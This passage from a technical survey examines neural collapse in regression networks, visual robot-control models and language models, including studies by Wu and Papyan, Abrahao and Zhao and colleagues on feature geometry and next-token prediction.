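A strong penalty can also remove differences that the target depends on. If $\lambda_W$ and $\lambda_H$ are both 1.5 in the example, $c$ is 2.25, which is between the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_Y$ (1 and 4). The features then lie on a line. The examples with targets $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ have features of zero, and the network predicts $(0,0)$ for both.

*Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (Dong, Adhikari and colleagues, 2025) found a similar loss in trained networks. The paper estimated intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on a possibly curved surface, by comparing each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. The features of collapsed networks typically had a lower intrinsic dimension than the targets. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the targets were six torques with an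 intrinsic dimension of 5.3, while the features of one collapsed network had an intrinsic dimension of 3.6. On Swimmer, some networks' features formed a curve inside the plane. NRC1 can't detect the curve because it still lies in the plane. The unconstrained features model doesn't explain the curve either, because its features can only collapse from a plane to a straight line.

Across five simulated robots, the more collapsed networks had higher test errors. With 1,000 HalfCheetah examples, though, test error was lowest when features and targets had about the same intrinsic dimension, while with 20,000 it kept falling as the features' dimension rose. Dong and colleagues explain that when a dataset is small or noisy, a network can use extra dimensions to fit chance patterns in the training data. They varied the dimension mainly through weight decay, which affects training in other ways too,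 and they describe the evidence as correlational. In classification, by contrast, they consider collapse beneficial, although classifiers can generalise equally well without it.

### Collapse below the last layer

Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, asked whether the pattern extends to earlier layers. They treat the part of the features that reflects the target as signal and the rest as noise, much as neural collapse separates class means from the scatter around them. For layer $l$, let $H^l$ hold the features of all examples, $\Sigma_H^l$ be their covariance matrix, and the columns of $U^l$ be its $t$ strongest directions. The four conditions are:

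1. Noise suppression: the share of variance outside the $t$ strongest directions, $1-\operatorname{tr}(U^{l\top}\Sigma_H^lU^l)/\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_H^l)$, is close to zero.
2. Signal–target alignment: the features within those directions have a centred kernel alignment (CKA) with the targets close to 1. CKA compares the inner products between examples in two sets of vectors, ignoring rotation and overall scale.
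3. Feature–weight alignment: the next weight matrix responds most strongly to the same $t$ directions. The measure is the average cosine of the angles between the two subspaces, which should approach 1.
4. Linear predictability: the best linear prediction of the targets from this layer has an error not much larger than that of the whole network.

They trained these networks:

| Dataset | Numbers to predict | Examples | Network | Weight decay |
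|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 2 | 1,000 | 8 layers, fully connected | 0.005 |
| Reacher | 2 | 1,000 | 8 layers, fully connected | 0.0001 |
| Hopper | 3 | 5,000 | 8 layers, fully connected | 0.001 |
| CARLA | 2 | 50,000 | ResNet-18 | 0.005 |
| UTKFace | 1 | 25,000 | ResNet-34 | 0.0005 |
| SGEMM | 4 | 240,000 | 8 layers, fully connected | 0.001 |

In every network, the four conditions held together in the last layer and in several layers before it. Earlier layers still carried a large share of noise. The collapsed layers appeared only after the training and test losses had levelled off.

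CKA alone is a weak test of whether a layer has kept the whole target, so the separate check of linear prediction error is important. In the four-example case with the weak penalty, the features have a CKA of 0.98 with the targets. If they kept only the direction from $(-2,-2)$ to $(2,2)$, CKA would still be 0.97. Rangamani and Unal argue that the first two conditions imply the fourth, but they assume that the signal is spread evenly over its $t$ directions, which rules out such a case.

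Some targets vary in fewer independent directions than the number of values they contain. Each target in the SGEMM dataset consists of four running times for the same computation on a graphics processor, and these are so closely related that they vary in essentially one direction. A second, artificial dataset had ten-dimensional targets that varied in only two directions. The collapsed layers used about one direction for SGEMM and two for the artificial data, so the features depend on how the targets vary, not only on the size of the output layer.

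Rangamani and Unal conclude that weight decay is necessary for deep collapse. On CARLA, networks collapsed with a weight decay of 0.005, but with 0, 0.00005 or 0.0005 they kept much more noise and their features aligned poorly with their weights. On SGEMM, noise fell towards zero even without weight decay, but the features and weights aligned only at 0.001. Weight decay may not be the only cause of compression, since Dong and colleagues found that dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and greater depth could compress last-layer features with little or no weight decay.

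The evidence that deep collapse helps generalisation is weak. Rangamani and Unal cite the small gap between training and test loss in their collapsed networks. But the CARLA networks that didn't collapse also had low training and test losses, and on artificial data a weight decay of 0.001 produced both collapse and higher losses.

### Clusters in visual control

In behaviour cloning, a network learns to control a robot by imitating an expert's recorded actions. In *Control-oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation*, Qi, Yin and Yang (2024) studied networks in which a vision encoder turns camera images into features and an action decoder turns those features into a sequence of movements. They looked for clusters in the encoder's output. Self-duality and the nearest-mean rule don't apply there because the decoder is not linear.

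The first task, a simulated moon landing, has four possible actions, and the features clustered by action. The other two tasks have continuous actions. In one, a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, and in the other, it stacks one block on another. Qi and colleagues first grouped similar action sequences into classes with an automatic clustering method, but the spread within classes rose during training relative to the distance between class means.

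They then defined classes by what the robot needed to achieve. The target's position relative to the block is given by two distances and an angle $(x,y,\theta)$, and their signs give $2^3=8$ classes. One class might be "move the block down and to the left, and turn it anticlockwise". With these classes, within-class spread fell during training, and the class means became more equal in length and in the angles between them. With 64 or 216 finer classes, the clustering was weaker and the spread sometimes rose again.

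The increasingly equal angles between class means are better evidence of clusters than the falling spread, which is not enough on its own. If the features merely copied $(x,y,\theta)$, with all three spread uniformly between −1 and 1, Galanti and colleagues' ratio $V$ would still average only 0.17 over pairs of classes, but the class means would lie at the corners of a cube, where the angles are unequal. Complete collapse to eight points would be harmful, because the decoder couldn't tell a block that is almost in place from one that is far away.

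Clustering didn't guarantee good control either. Networks with an older type of decoder, an LSTM, clustered similarly but performed much worse. Still, Qi and colleagues tried encouraging it when demonstrations were scarce. They trained the encoder for 50 epochs to reduce within-class spread and equalise the lengths and angles of the class means, then trained the whole network for another 50. The comparison network trained normally for 100 epochs. With 100 demonstrations each of pushing blocks shaped like the letters R, O, B and T, the average share of the target that the block ended up covering was:

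| Encoder and training | R (%) | O (%) | B (%) | T (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, normal | 20.2 | 42.3 | 38.5 | 24.1 |
| ResNet, clustered first | 36.0 | 72.0 | 50.4 | 34.7 |
| DINOv2, normal | 19.0 | 37.5 | 24.6 | 19.4 |
| DINOv2, clustered first | 21.1 | 46.0 | 24.7 | 24.7 |

With a real robot arm, successes out of ten rose from 2 to 4 with 50 demonstrations and from 5 to 8 with 100. On a cluttered table with 200 demonstrations, they rose from 6 to 9. Ten trials are too few to settle any one comparison, but successes rose in all three. However, the gains may not come from the simplex geometry, because pretraining used the block's true position relative to the target, which the comparison network never received.

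### Classes with an order

A simplex places all classes equally far apart, which may be wrong for actions that have a natural order. Son, Kim and Seo (2026), in *Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation*, trained robots to drive towards a place shown in a photograph. They divided the directions ahead into five classes, from far left to far right. Their pretraining put the class means in order along a line and reduced variation within each class away from that line. They compared it with a version of Qi and colleagues' simplex pretraining, using 100 simulated trips per route:

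| Route | No pretraining (% success) | Simplex (% success) | Ordered line (% success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor, mostly straight | 92 | 86 | 96 |
| Indoor, intersection | 17 | 12 | 91 |
| Outdoor, mostly straight | 88 | 89 | 94 |
| Outdoor, several intersections | 48 | 40 | 74 |

Direction labels alone don't explain the improvement. When Son and colleagues pretrained the encoder as an ordinary classifier of the five directions, success on the last route was only 16 percent. The method's success also depended on the number of classes. With three direction classes, success on that route was 2 percent. Son and colleagues attribute this to classes 60 degrees wide, which group together scenes that require different steering. With seven classes, success was 50 percent, and they attribute this to errors in the measured angles, which put more examples in the wrong class when the classes are narrow.

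## Do language models collapse to one point per next token?

Unlike robot controllers, language models have an obvious set of classes, the possible next tokens. As these models grow and train for longer, they move towards some of the properties of neural collapse, but they don't collapse, because the features of contexts that lead to the same next token remain widely scattered, even in models with billions of parameters.

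### The next token as a class

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the network turns the tokens so far, known as the context, into a feature vector. As in an image classifier, a linear layer then scores every class. Here the classes are the tokens in the vocabulary, and the correct label is the token that comes next.

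If every word is one token, the sentence "The dog chased the cat" provides four training examples. "The" belongs to the class "dog", "The dog" to the class "chased", and so on. The class "cat" contains every context that precedes "cat" in the training text, such as "The dog chased the" and "She had always wanted a". Under NC1, all these contexts would map to the same point. If the points for different tokens stayed apart, the features would identify the next token with certainty, so full collapse would mean the model had memorised its training text.

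### Four missing conditions

*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four conditions under which researchers expect neural collapse and points out that language modelling normally meets none of them.

One condition for neural collapse is that the feature space has enough dimensions for the class means to form a simplex. In a language model, each token in the vocabulary is a class. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 about 128,000, far more than the number of features in either model. Their class means can at best approach hyperspherical uniformity, an even spread over a sphere.

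The second condition is equal class sizes. In TinyStories, the collection of children's stories that Wu and Papyan used, a token occurs about 16,000 times on average, but the standard deviation is over 32,000. A few hundred common tokens account for much of the text.

The third is that the same input always has the same label. More than half of the texts in TinyStories begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in only about three quarters of those. A network given only these words computes the same features each time, so its best prediction assigns the comma a probability of 0.75, and its average loss at that position is at least 0.56.

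However, exact repeats become rare as contexts get longer. Wu and Papyan packed about nine stories into each training sequence, so most story openings have different contexts because different stories come before them. *Structure Before Collapse* argues that because exact repeats are rare, most training examples in modern language models effectively have a single correct label. A large enough network could in principle memorise them all, but it would have to use irrelevant details of the preceding story to tell one "Once upon a time" from another.

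Memorising that much would also take long training, which is the fourth condition. Developers usually train language models for at most a few passes over the data, because further passes bring little improvement on new text. Training error never gets close to zero, so the terminal phase never begins.

### What happens when the conditions hold

Fine-tuning a language model on a task with a few labels restores ordinary classification. Suppose that a model with 768 features learns to label film reviews as positive or negative. There are now two classes, which easily fit into the feature space. The developer can make them equally large, each review has one label, and training can continue until the model makes no errors. (Fine-tuning a chatbot on example answers is different, because the model still predicts one token after another.)

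Collapse requires long training as well as the first three conditions. BERT, for example, showed no strong evidence of variability collapse after a standard amount of training. For image networks, *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) reports that fine-tuned models perform better when their features on the new task's data are more collapsed. It also proposes a fine-tuning method that encourages this collapse while training at least 90 percent fewer parameters.

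*Structure Before Collapse* tests for collapse in transformers trained from scratch on an artificial language. Each of the 800 inputs combines a unique number, a shade of colour and a variety of shape, such as "768 dark-red small-circle", and the model predicts one of eight labels, such as "red circle". Early in training, around epoch 30, inputs that shared a colour or a shape had similar features even when their labels differed. By epoch 10,000, the features of the largest model, which had eight layers and 64 features, depended mostly on the label and had moved towards a simplex. The features of smaller models moved less far. The transformer architecture therefore doesn't prevent collapse when there are few labels, no ambiguity and thousands of epochs.

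### A test on 230 small language models

Wu and Papyan (a co-author of the original 2020 study) measured how close language models come to collapse under normal conditions. They trained 230 models on TinyStories, a set of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote using about 1,500 words a child would know. They chose it because small models can learn it well. When they tried WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, their models struggled to write coherent sentences.

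| Part of the design | Values |
|---|---|
| Training text | 2.1 million stories, 470 million tokens |
| Classes | 29,233 different tokens |
| Width (number of features) | 64, 128, 256, 512, 768 or 1,024 |
| Depth | 1, 2, 4, 8 or 12 layers |
| Parameters | 3.4 million to 205 million |
| Training | 1, 3 or 10 epochs |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 or 0.1 |

Even the widest models had almost 29 classes for every feature dimension. Wu and Papyan don't name the optimizer, but they adapted a standard training script from the software company Hugging Face, and that script uses AdamW by default.

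After training, they ran the whole training set through each model and computed the mean and variance of the features for every next token. Their measure of NC1 starts from Galanti and colleagues' ratio $V$ and divides it by an additional power of the distance between the two class means:

$$\frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_{c'}^2}{2\,\|\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\|^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\|\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\|^{k}},\qquad k=2,$$

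where $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance of the features of class $c$. They averaged this over all pairs of tokens. The extra factor gives more weight to pairs whose means are close together, which are the ones that a model is most likely to confuse.

The extra factor also makes the measure depend on the overall size of the features. Take two classes with a variance of 1 each and means that are 2 apart. $V$ is 0.25 and the modified measure is 0.0625. If all the features double, the variances and the distance between the means both become 4. $V$ is still 0.25, but the modified measure drops to 0.0156, although the arrangement has not changed. This matters because Wu and Papyan found that class means get longer as models become wider and train for longer.

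Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, describes how a measure of this form can mislead. An earlier version of the paper reported that larger models had 145 times less variation, but Abrahao attributes a factor of 64 to their greater width alone. With $k=0$, which removes the dependence on size, the trend across the Pythia models was flat or slightly reversed. The audit concerns Abrahao's own results, so it doesn't establish how much of Wu and Papyan's trend has the same cause. Recalculating their measure with $k=0$ would answer that.

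### Which properties develop with scale

In Wu and Papyan's measurements, NC1 fell sharply as the models grew, more with width than with depth. More epochs and stronger weight decay lowered it further.

The class means did not approach a simplex. In a simplex, every pair of class means has the same cosine, but the variation in these cosines increased with both width and depth. The fall in the average cosine to about 0.001 is weak evidence of a simplex. Abrahao points out that if $C$ centred vectors have equal lengths, their average cosine is always $-1/(C-1)$, however unevenly they are arranged, because they add up to zero.

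Hyperspherical uniformity developed much more clearly. Wu and Papyan scaled the centred class means to length one and took the logarithm of the distance between each pair. The variation in these logarithms fell steadily as model size increased.

Self-duality did not develop with scale. The average cosine between a token's weight vector and its class mean rose with more training, but showed no meaningful trend with width or depth. Wu and Papyan therefore proposed a weaker property, uniform duality, which requires only that this cosine be similar for all tokens. If every weight vector had a cosine of 0.3 with its class mean, uniform duality would hold perfectly and self-duality would fail. The cosines varied less across tokens as width increased, but more as depth increased.

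The training method may explain the missing self-duality. If the optimizer was AdamW, its separate weight decay could have kept the weights from aligning with the class means, as it does in image classifiers. Another possible cause is that the linear layer uses the same vectors that represent tokens in the input. The models' reported sizes are consistent only with this sharing, which *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes as typical. A shared vector has to represent "cat" as a word already read and also score "cat" as the next word, and the best vector for one task may not be the best for the other.

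The last measure was how often the model's top choice on new text matched the token with the nearest class mean. Agreement was far above chance and generally rose with model size and training.

### Size as a confounder

Across the 230 models, several of these measures correlated with validation loss, the average loss on new stories. Wu and Papyan report an $R^2$, the share of the variation in loss that a fitted line accounts for, of 0.92 for NC1, 0.89 for nearest-mean agreement, 0.84 for hyperspherical uniformity and 0.69 for uniform duality. The relationship with self-duality was negligible.

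These fits can't show that collapse helps a model predict new text. Larger models have lower losses for many reasons, so anything that changes steadily with size will also correlate with loss. For example, the average length of the class means isn't a property of neural collapse, yet it grows with width and correlates with validation loss. Batch sizes also differed, with 16 sequences per update for one-layer models and four for 12-layer models, so the deepest models received four times as many updates per epoch.

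Wu and Papyan therefore ran a second test on 21 models of the same size, each with two layers and 768 features. The models trained for one epoch with a weight decay of 0.0005 and differed only in the random seed that set the order of the training data. To check whether a relationship could be due to chance, Wu and Papyan shuffled the pairing between the measures and the losses 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled data fitted at least as well. This share is the p-value:

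| Property | $R^2$, 230 models of different sizes | $R^2$, 21 models of the same size | p-value, same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC1 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| Equal lengths | – | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Equal angles | – | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| Hyperspherical uniformity | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Self-duality | negligible | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| Uniform duality | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Nearest-mean agreement | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

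With size held constant, the relationship for NC1 is much weaker and only just passes the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Since the test covers seven measures, a stricter threshold of about 0.007 (0.05 divided by seven) would be more appropriate. Hyperspherical uniformity, nearest-mean agreement and self-duality meet it, but NC1 and equal angles don't.

Uniform duality is related to the loss across model sizes but not among models of the same size, so model size probably explains the relationship. Self-duality doesn't grow with model size, but it is related to the loss when size is fixed. Wu and Papyan suggest that self-duality could be a subtle sign of how well a model generalises.

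The test gives some evidence that feature geometry is linked to prediction beyond the effect of size. It covers only one small architecture after a single epoch, and $R^2$ doesn't show whether a relationship is positive or negative. The test also can't establish whether the geometry affects the loss, because the order of the data could influence both.

### Words with several meanings

Wu and Papyan also looked at individual tokens in one of their largest models, which had 12 layers and 1,024 features. Fifteen words with several meanings, such as "bat", "ring" and "bank", had class means that were on average about a quarter shorter than those of other tokens. We would expect this if the contexts for each meaning gather in different places. For example, if half of the contexts for "bat" share one vector and half share another, and the two vectors are equally long and at right angles, their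 average is 71 percent as long as either one. However, "date" and "match" had means of above-average length.

First names such as "Sarah" and "Kevin" varied less than the average token by the modified measure. Names tend to appear in more distinctive contexts than other words. How tightly a token's features cluster therefore seems to depend partly on how the word is used, which training would not change.

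### Larger models

Wu and Papyan called for tests on much larger models. Abrahao's study comes closest to a replication. It covers 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It groups their features by next token on text from WikiText-103 and reports how much of the total variance lies within the classes, rather than a ratio. Full collapse would bring this share to zero. Rupa's cutoff for a collapsed image classifier corresponds to a share of about 1 percent.

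The shares in eight of the models were:

| Model | About 500 common tokens (%) | About 25,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million | 82.5 | 82.9 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 84.0 | 83.5 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 91.4 | 90.7 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 85.7 | 84.5 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 88.5 | 87.4 |
| GPT-2 Small, 124 million | 90.5 | 90.7 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 68.8 | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 80.2 | 80.0 |

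The largest Pythia model has about a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest, but a slightly higher share of its variance is within classes. The share doesn't change consistently with size in any model family. GPT-2 XL has the lowest share, but Abrahao treats it as a special case because its averages for groups of similar tokens lie almost on a line.

Two features of the study could make collapse look weaker than it is. Abrahao measured the layer before the last, while collapse is usually strongest in the last, and used text from WikiText-103, which the models were not trained on. But four of the models gave similar results on a sample of the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia, with 83 to 87 percent of the variance within classes. The choice of layer and text is unlikely to explain the gap between 80 percent and 1 percent.

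The results don't directly contradict Wu and Papyan's. The TinyStories models were trained on up to ten repetitions of a small, simple dataset, which favours collapse. Abrahao also weights each token by how often it occurs, so common words dominate the average, whereas rare words dominate Wu and Papyan's because they count every pair of tokens equally. Still, a model can improve on Wu and Papyan's measure while most of its variation remains within classes. Abrahao argues that this variation carries contextual information the model needs.

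The shares also don't mean that the models confuse most tokens. As with ImageNet classifiers, the scatter can spread over hundreds of directions.

### One property at a time

Xu and colleagues measured collapse in BERT, which predicts hidden words in a sentence rather than the next word. It has 768 features and a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. They compared the original model with three versions that other researchers had altered to reduce gender bias, each on a different collection of text.

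On a list of 425 words related to gender, uniform duality improved in all three altered models. In one, for example, the standard deviation of the cosines between weights and class means fell from 0.096 to 0.070. Within-class variation fell in one model but rose in the other two, and nearest-mean prediction got worse in all three. Over the whole vocabulary, uniform duality improved in only two models. The evidence supports only a more consistent match between weights and class means for a small set of words, although the paper's title calls such models "collapsed".

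The study also shows that the results depend on the text. Over the whole vocabulary, the ratio $V$ for the original BERT was 0.34 on one collection of text and 1.31 on another. Comparisons between language models are therefore meaningful only if they use the same text.

### Changing the architecture to strengthen clustering

Zhang and Papyan (2026), in *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, changed the transformer itself in a way that strengthened clustering by next token. The change concerns attention, the operation through which each token's features draw on those of other tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. A head computes a matrix $P$ of weights, in which every row adds up to one, and uses it to form weighted averages. A Laplacian head replaces $P$ with $I-P$. Leaving out a normalisation step, the two updates are

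$$X\leftarrow X+P\,XA\qquad\text{and}\qquad X\leftarrow X+(I-P)\,XA ,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the features of the tokens in a sequence and $A$ is a matrix that the network learns. An ordinary head adds a weighted average to each token. A Laplacian head adds the difference between the token and that average.

Suppose two tokens each have a single feature, with values 1 and 3, and attend equally to themselves and each other, so the average is 2. If $A=-0.5$, an ordinary head subtracts 1 from both, giving 0 and 2, which are as far apart as before. A Laplacian head moves both halfway towards the average, to 1.5 and 2.5. The Laplacian head can therefore control the spread within a sequence directly, without additional parameters.

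Zhang and Papyan trained language models of three sizes, replacing different numbers of heads. They measured the loss on new text in bits per byte, where lower is better:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Ordinary heads | All heads Laplacian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 1.3 billion | 0.8775 | 0.8741 |
| 477 million | 5.2 billion | 0.7624 | 0.7570 |
| 1.45 billion | 16.7 billion | 0.6850 | 0.6790 |

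The improvements are small, between 0.4 and 0.9 percent, but they occurred at every size and generally grew with the number of Laplacian heads. When Zhang and Papyan grouped features by next token, the share of variance between classes also rose as they replaced more heads, which they call stronger linguistic collapse. As in Abrahao's study, they measured features just before the end of the network, in the second-to-last block. They measured only the spread within and between classes, not whether the class means became more evenly arranged or better aligned with the weights.

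This comparison avoids the main problem with the 230 models, because the models with and without Laplacian heads had the same size and training. It still doesn't prove that tighter clusters caused the lower loss. The new heads also concentrated the features within each sequence into fewer directions, and either change could be a side effect of whatever improved the predictions. Too much smoothing within a sequence would also hurt predictions, because most tokens in a sentence have different next tokens, and a model that made all their features alike would lose the information it needs to predict them.

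## Why do language models keep variation that collapse would remove?

Researchers have offered three explanations for the variation in language models' features. It could reflect which tokens can follow which contexts. It could belong to an early stage of training and fade with enough further training. Or it could be information that the model needs to choose the right token. Measurements on real models count against the second explanation, but no study has established what most of the variation does.

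### What collapse would erase

Long contexts almost never repeat, so most training examples effectively have a single label. *Structure Before Collapse* points out that collapse theory then predicts features that depend only on that label. The features for different tokens would spread out as evenly as the number of dimensions allows, whatever the tokens mean, so "tea" would be no closer to "coffee" than to "of".

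Yet language models learn about meaning. *Beyond Co-occurence*, an earlier version of the same study, gives the example of models treating "red" as more similar to "blue" than to "circle". After "Mary broke the", a good model favours words for rigid, medium-sized objects.

Collapse would remove both the differences between contexts that precede the same token and the uneven distances between tokens that reflect their meanings. A theory can explain why language models keep one kind of variation without explaining why they keep the other.

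### Tokens that can follow a context

The first explanation relies on the contexts that do repeat. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) merged identical contexts and recorded how often each token follows each one. A context's support is the set of tokens that follow it at least once. The researchers then applied the unconstrained features model, with one free feature vector for each distinct context, and let the penalty on weights and features shrink to zero.

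In that limit, the scores split into two parts. One part stays finite and sets the right odds between tokens in the support. If "tea" follows a context nine times as often as "coffee", its score is higher by $\log 9\approx2.2$. The other part grows without limit and pushes the scores of all other tokens down. Its direction is the matrix $L$, with one row per token and one column per context, that has the smallest sum of singular values subject to

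$$L_{zj}=L_{z'j},\qquad L_{zj}\ge L_{vj}+1,$$

where tokens $z$ and $z'$ can follow context $j$ and token $v$ cannot. These conditions depend only on the supports, so the frequencies have no influence on the growing part.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, use a simpler matrix as a stand-in for $L$. It has a 1 where a token can follow a context and a 0 elsewhere, and each column is then centred by subtracting its average. For example, take three tokens and four contexts:

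| | She drank a cup of | He poured the hot | At four o'clock they served | The Italian café served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| coffee | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| cake | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every column has an average of 2/3, so centring turns each 1 into 1/3 and each 0 into −2/3. The singular value decomposition of the result has two directions:

| Strength | Pattern across tea, coffee and cake | Pattern across the four contexts |
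|---|---|---|
| 1.29 | $(1,1,-2)/\sqrt6$ | $(2,2,-1,-1)/\sqrt{10}$ |
| 1.00 | $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ | $(0,0,1,-1)/\sqrt2$ |

The stronger direction separates the drinks from the cake. It also separates contexts that allow only drinks from contexts that also allow cake. The weaker direction separates tea from coffee.

Multiplying each pattern by the square root of its strength gives the weight vectors and the features. The features of the first two contexts are both at $(0.72,\,0)$, and those of the others are at $(-0.36,\,0.71)$ and $(-0.36,\,-0.71)$. The weight vectors of "tea" and "coffee" are 113 degrees apart, and each is 123 degrees from the weight vector of "cake". In a simplex, all three angles would be 120 degrees. The two drinks are therefore slightly closer to each other than to "cake", although nothing in the data labels them as drinks.

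The centred matrix generally only approximates $L$. Zhao and colleagues proved that it is exact when every possible set of $k$ tokens is the support of exactly one context. They also gave a test that guarantees exactness in other cases, and this example passes it.

### Collapse by support

The feature vectors of contexts with the same support end up pointing in the same direction, which Zhao and colleagues call subspace collapse. This happens even if the contexts give those words different probabilities, such as when "tea" follows "She drank a cup of" nine times out of ten and "coffee" follows "He poured the hot" nine times out of ten. The scores for the two contexts must keep a fixed difference, but that difference affects the vectors' directions less as the vectors grow. When the growing part of the scores is 10 times the centred matrix, the two contexts' feature vectors are about 24 degrees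 apart. At 100 times, they are 2.5 degrees apart.

This kind of collapse leaves plenty of variation within each next-token class. In the example, "tea" follows contexts at two different points, and so does "cake". If all four contexts are equally common and each context's possible next tokens are equally likely, about 70 percent of the variance in the features lies within next-token classes. The features are already at the theory's optimum, so more training would not remove this variation. The percentage depends on the example, but in general a context that could continue in several ways has one feature vector, which counts towards the class of every token that actually follows.

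The theory also predicts the order of learning. For a version with squared error and very small starting weights, Zhao and Thrampoulidis show that each direction appears abruptly, after a time inversely proportional to its strength. In the example, the split between drinks and cake takes 77 percent as long to appear as the split between tea and coffee. They observed a similar order in a two-layer transformer trained on sentences about living things. By epoch 20 it distinguished animals from plants, and between epochs 40 and 200 it learned finer groups, such as animals that live in water.

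### How well the theory fits language

Zhao and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on simplified children's stories, with 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts, until the loss was within roughly 0.0001 of its minimum. The similarities between features closely resembled the predicted pattern. In a 12-layer transformer trained on 100 stories, contexts with the same set of possible next tokens also had closely aligned features, while contexts with no next tokens in common had weakly related features. Both models fit their data almost perfectly, which ordinary language models do not.

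Zhao and Thrampoulidis looked for meaning in larger collections, each with 1,000 tokens and 10,000 contexts. Single directions were mostly uninterpretable, but combinations of the first few were easier to interpret. When they grouped tokens by their signs on the top five to seven directions, some groups contained mainly past-tense verbs, names, months or numbers. They found similar groups in GPT-2, but took those directions from the model's weights rather than from a support matrix. The GPT-2 result therefore shows that the weights reflect meaning, but it doesn't test where that structure came from.

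The theory also assumes at least as many features as tokens. With fewer features, Zhao and Thrampoulidis expect the model to keep only the strongest directions. They tested this in a simplified model with three features, much smaller than GPT-2, which has 768 features and roughly 50,000 tokens.

The most serious limitation is that shared next tokens explain the similarity of "tea" and "coffee" only if some contexts have more than one next token. If no context repeats, as in the puzzle, each column of the matrix contains a single 1. If all tokens are also equally common, every direction has the same strength and the tokens form a simplex. If some are more common than others, they form the SELI geometry, in which distances reflect frequency but not meaning.

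Zhao and Thrampoulidis answer that language models predict a token at every position, so each text also supplies many short contexts, and short contexts do repeat. The contexts in their own collections were two to six tokens long. *Structure Before Collapse* agrees that contexts repeat for roughly the first ten tokens, but these are a tiny fraction of the predictions in a text thousands of tokens long. It is an open question whether these early predictions are enough to teach a model about meaning.

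### Early clusters that fade

*Structure Before Collapse* removes repeated contexts to test whether meaning can appear without them. In its artificial language of coloured shapes, each input contains a unique number, so no input ever has two labels. The eight labels combine two colours with four shapes, but the inputs name only particular shades and varieties, so the model never sees the word "red" on its own. Nothing in the labels indicates that "red circle" has more in common with "red square" than with "blue star".

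The experiment covered transformers with 1, 2, 4 or 8 layers and 4, 6, 8, 16, 32 or 64 features, trained for 10,000 epochs each. At intervals, the researchers computed the inner product between the features of every pair of inputs and correlated these values with two ideal patterns:

| Pair of inputs | Meaning pattern | Label pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Same colour and shape | 2 | 1 |
| Same colour or same shape, but not both | 1 | 0 |
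| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The correlation with the meaning pattern rose early, in some models almost to 1, and then declined. The correlation with the label pattern kept rising. The larger models went further in both directions, with clearer groups by colour and shape early on and a closer approach to the simplex later. The early clusters are therefore not a sign that the models lacked room to separate the labels. (Models with four or six features did lack room, because a simplex with eight corners needs seven dimensions.)

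The two patterns overlap because inputs with the same label also share both attributes. Their correlation is 0.71, so a perfectly collapsed model would still appear to match the meaning pattern fairly well. The study therefore repeats the analysis using only pairs with different labels. Early in training, those that shared an attribute were more similar than those that did not, and the gap later shrank. A version of NC1 that groups inputs by attribute showed the same rise and fall. This measure is less reliable for comparing models of different widths, because a narrow model compresses all its features whether or not they share a meaning.

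The late stage was weaker in two other languages. In one, sentences follow a fixed template, and the types of subject and verb together determine the type of object. Some types are much more common than others, and the features retained some extra structure at the end. In the other, brackets mark a tree structure that determines which earlier word controls the next one. Groups by meaning were still faintly visible after 10,000 epochs, most clearly in models with only 8 or 16 features. In both languages, width affected the outcome more than depth.

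On the coloured shapes, groups based on meaning could persist in the early and middle layers while the last layer approached the simplex.

### Adding the input back to the theory

The unconstrained features model can't produce the early stage because it ignores the inputs. *Structure Before Collapse* proposes a modest change, the spherical bag-of-words model. Each token in the input has a learned vector. The model adds up the vectors of the tokens in an input, rescales the sum to length one and passes it to the linear layer:

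$$\text{scores}=W\,\frac{Hx}{\|Hx\|},$$

where $x$ marks the tokens present and the columns of $H$ are their vectors. If one input contains "red", a training step on it changes the vector for "red", which moves the features of every other red input too.

The paper proves this for the first step of gradient descent, with the weights fixed at a simplex and features that initially favour no label. Before rescaling, the features of an input with label $c$ change by approximately

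$$\alpha\eta\Big(w_c+m\sum_k s_{ck}\,w_k\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\alpha$ is one over the initial feature length, $m$ is the number of inputs per label, and $s_{ck}$ counts the attributes that labels $c$ and $k$ share. A red circle therefore moves towards the weight vectors of all red shapes and of the blue circle, as well as its own.

For two colours and four shapes with many inputs per label, the formula gives a cosine of 0.43 between the changes for two labels that share a colour, −0.14 for two that share a shape, and −0.71 for two that share neither. In a simplex, all three cosines would be −0.14. Colour has the stronger effect because each colour appears in four labels and each shape in two.

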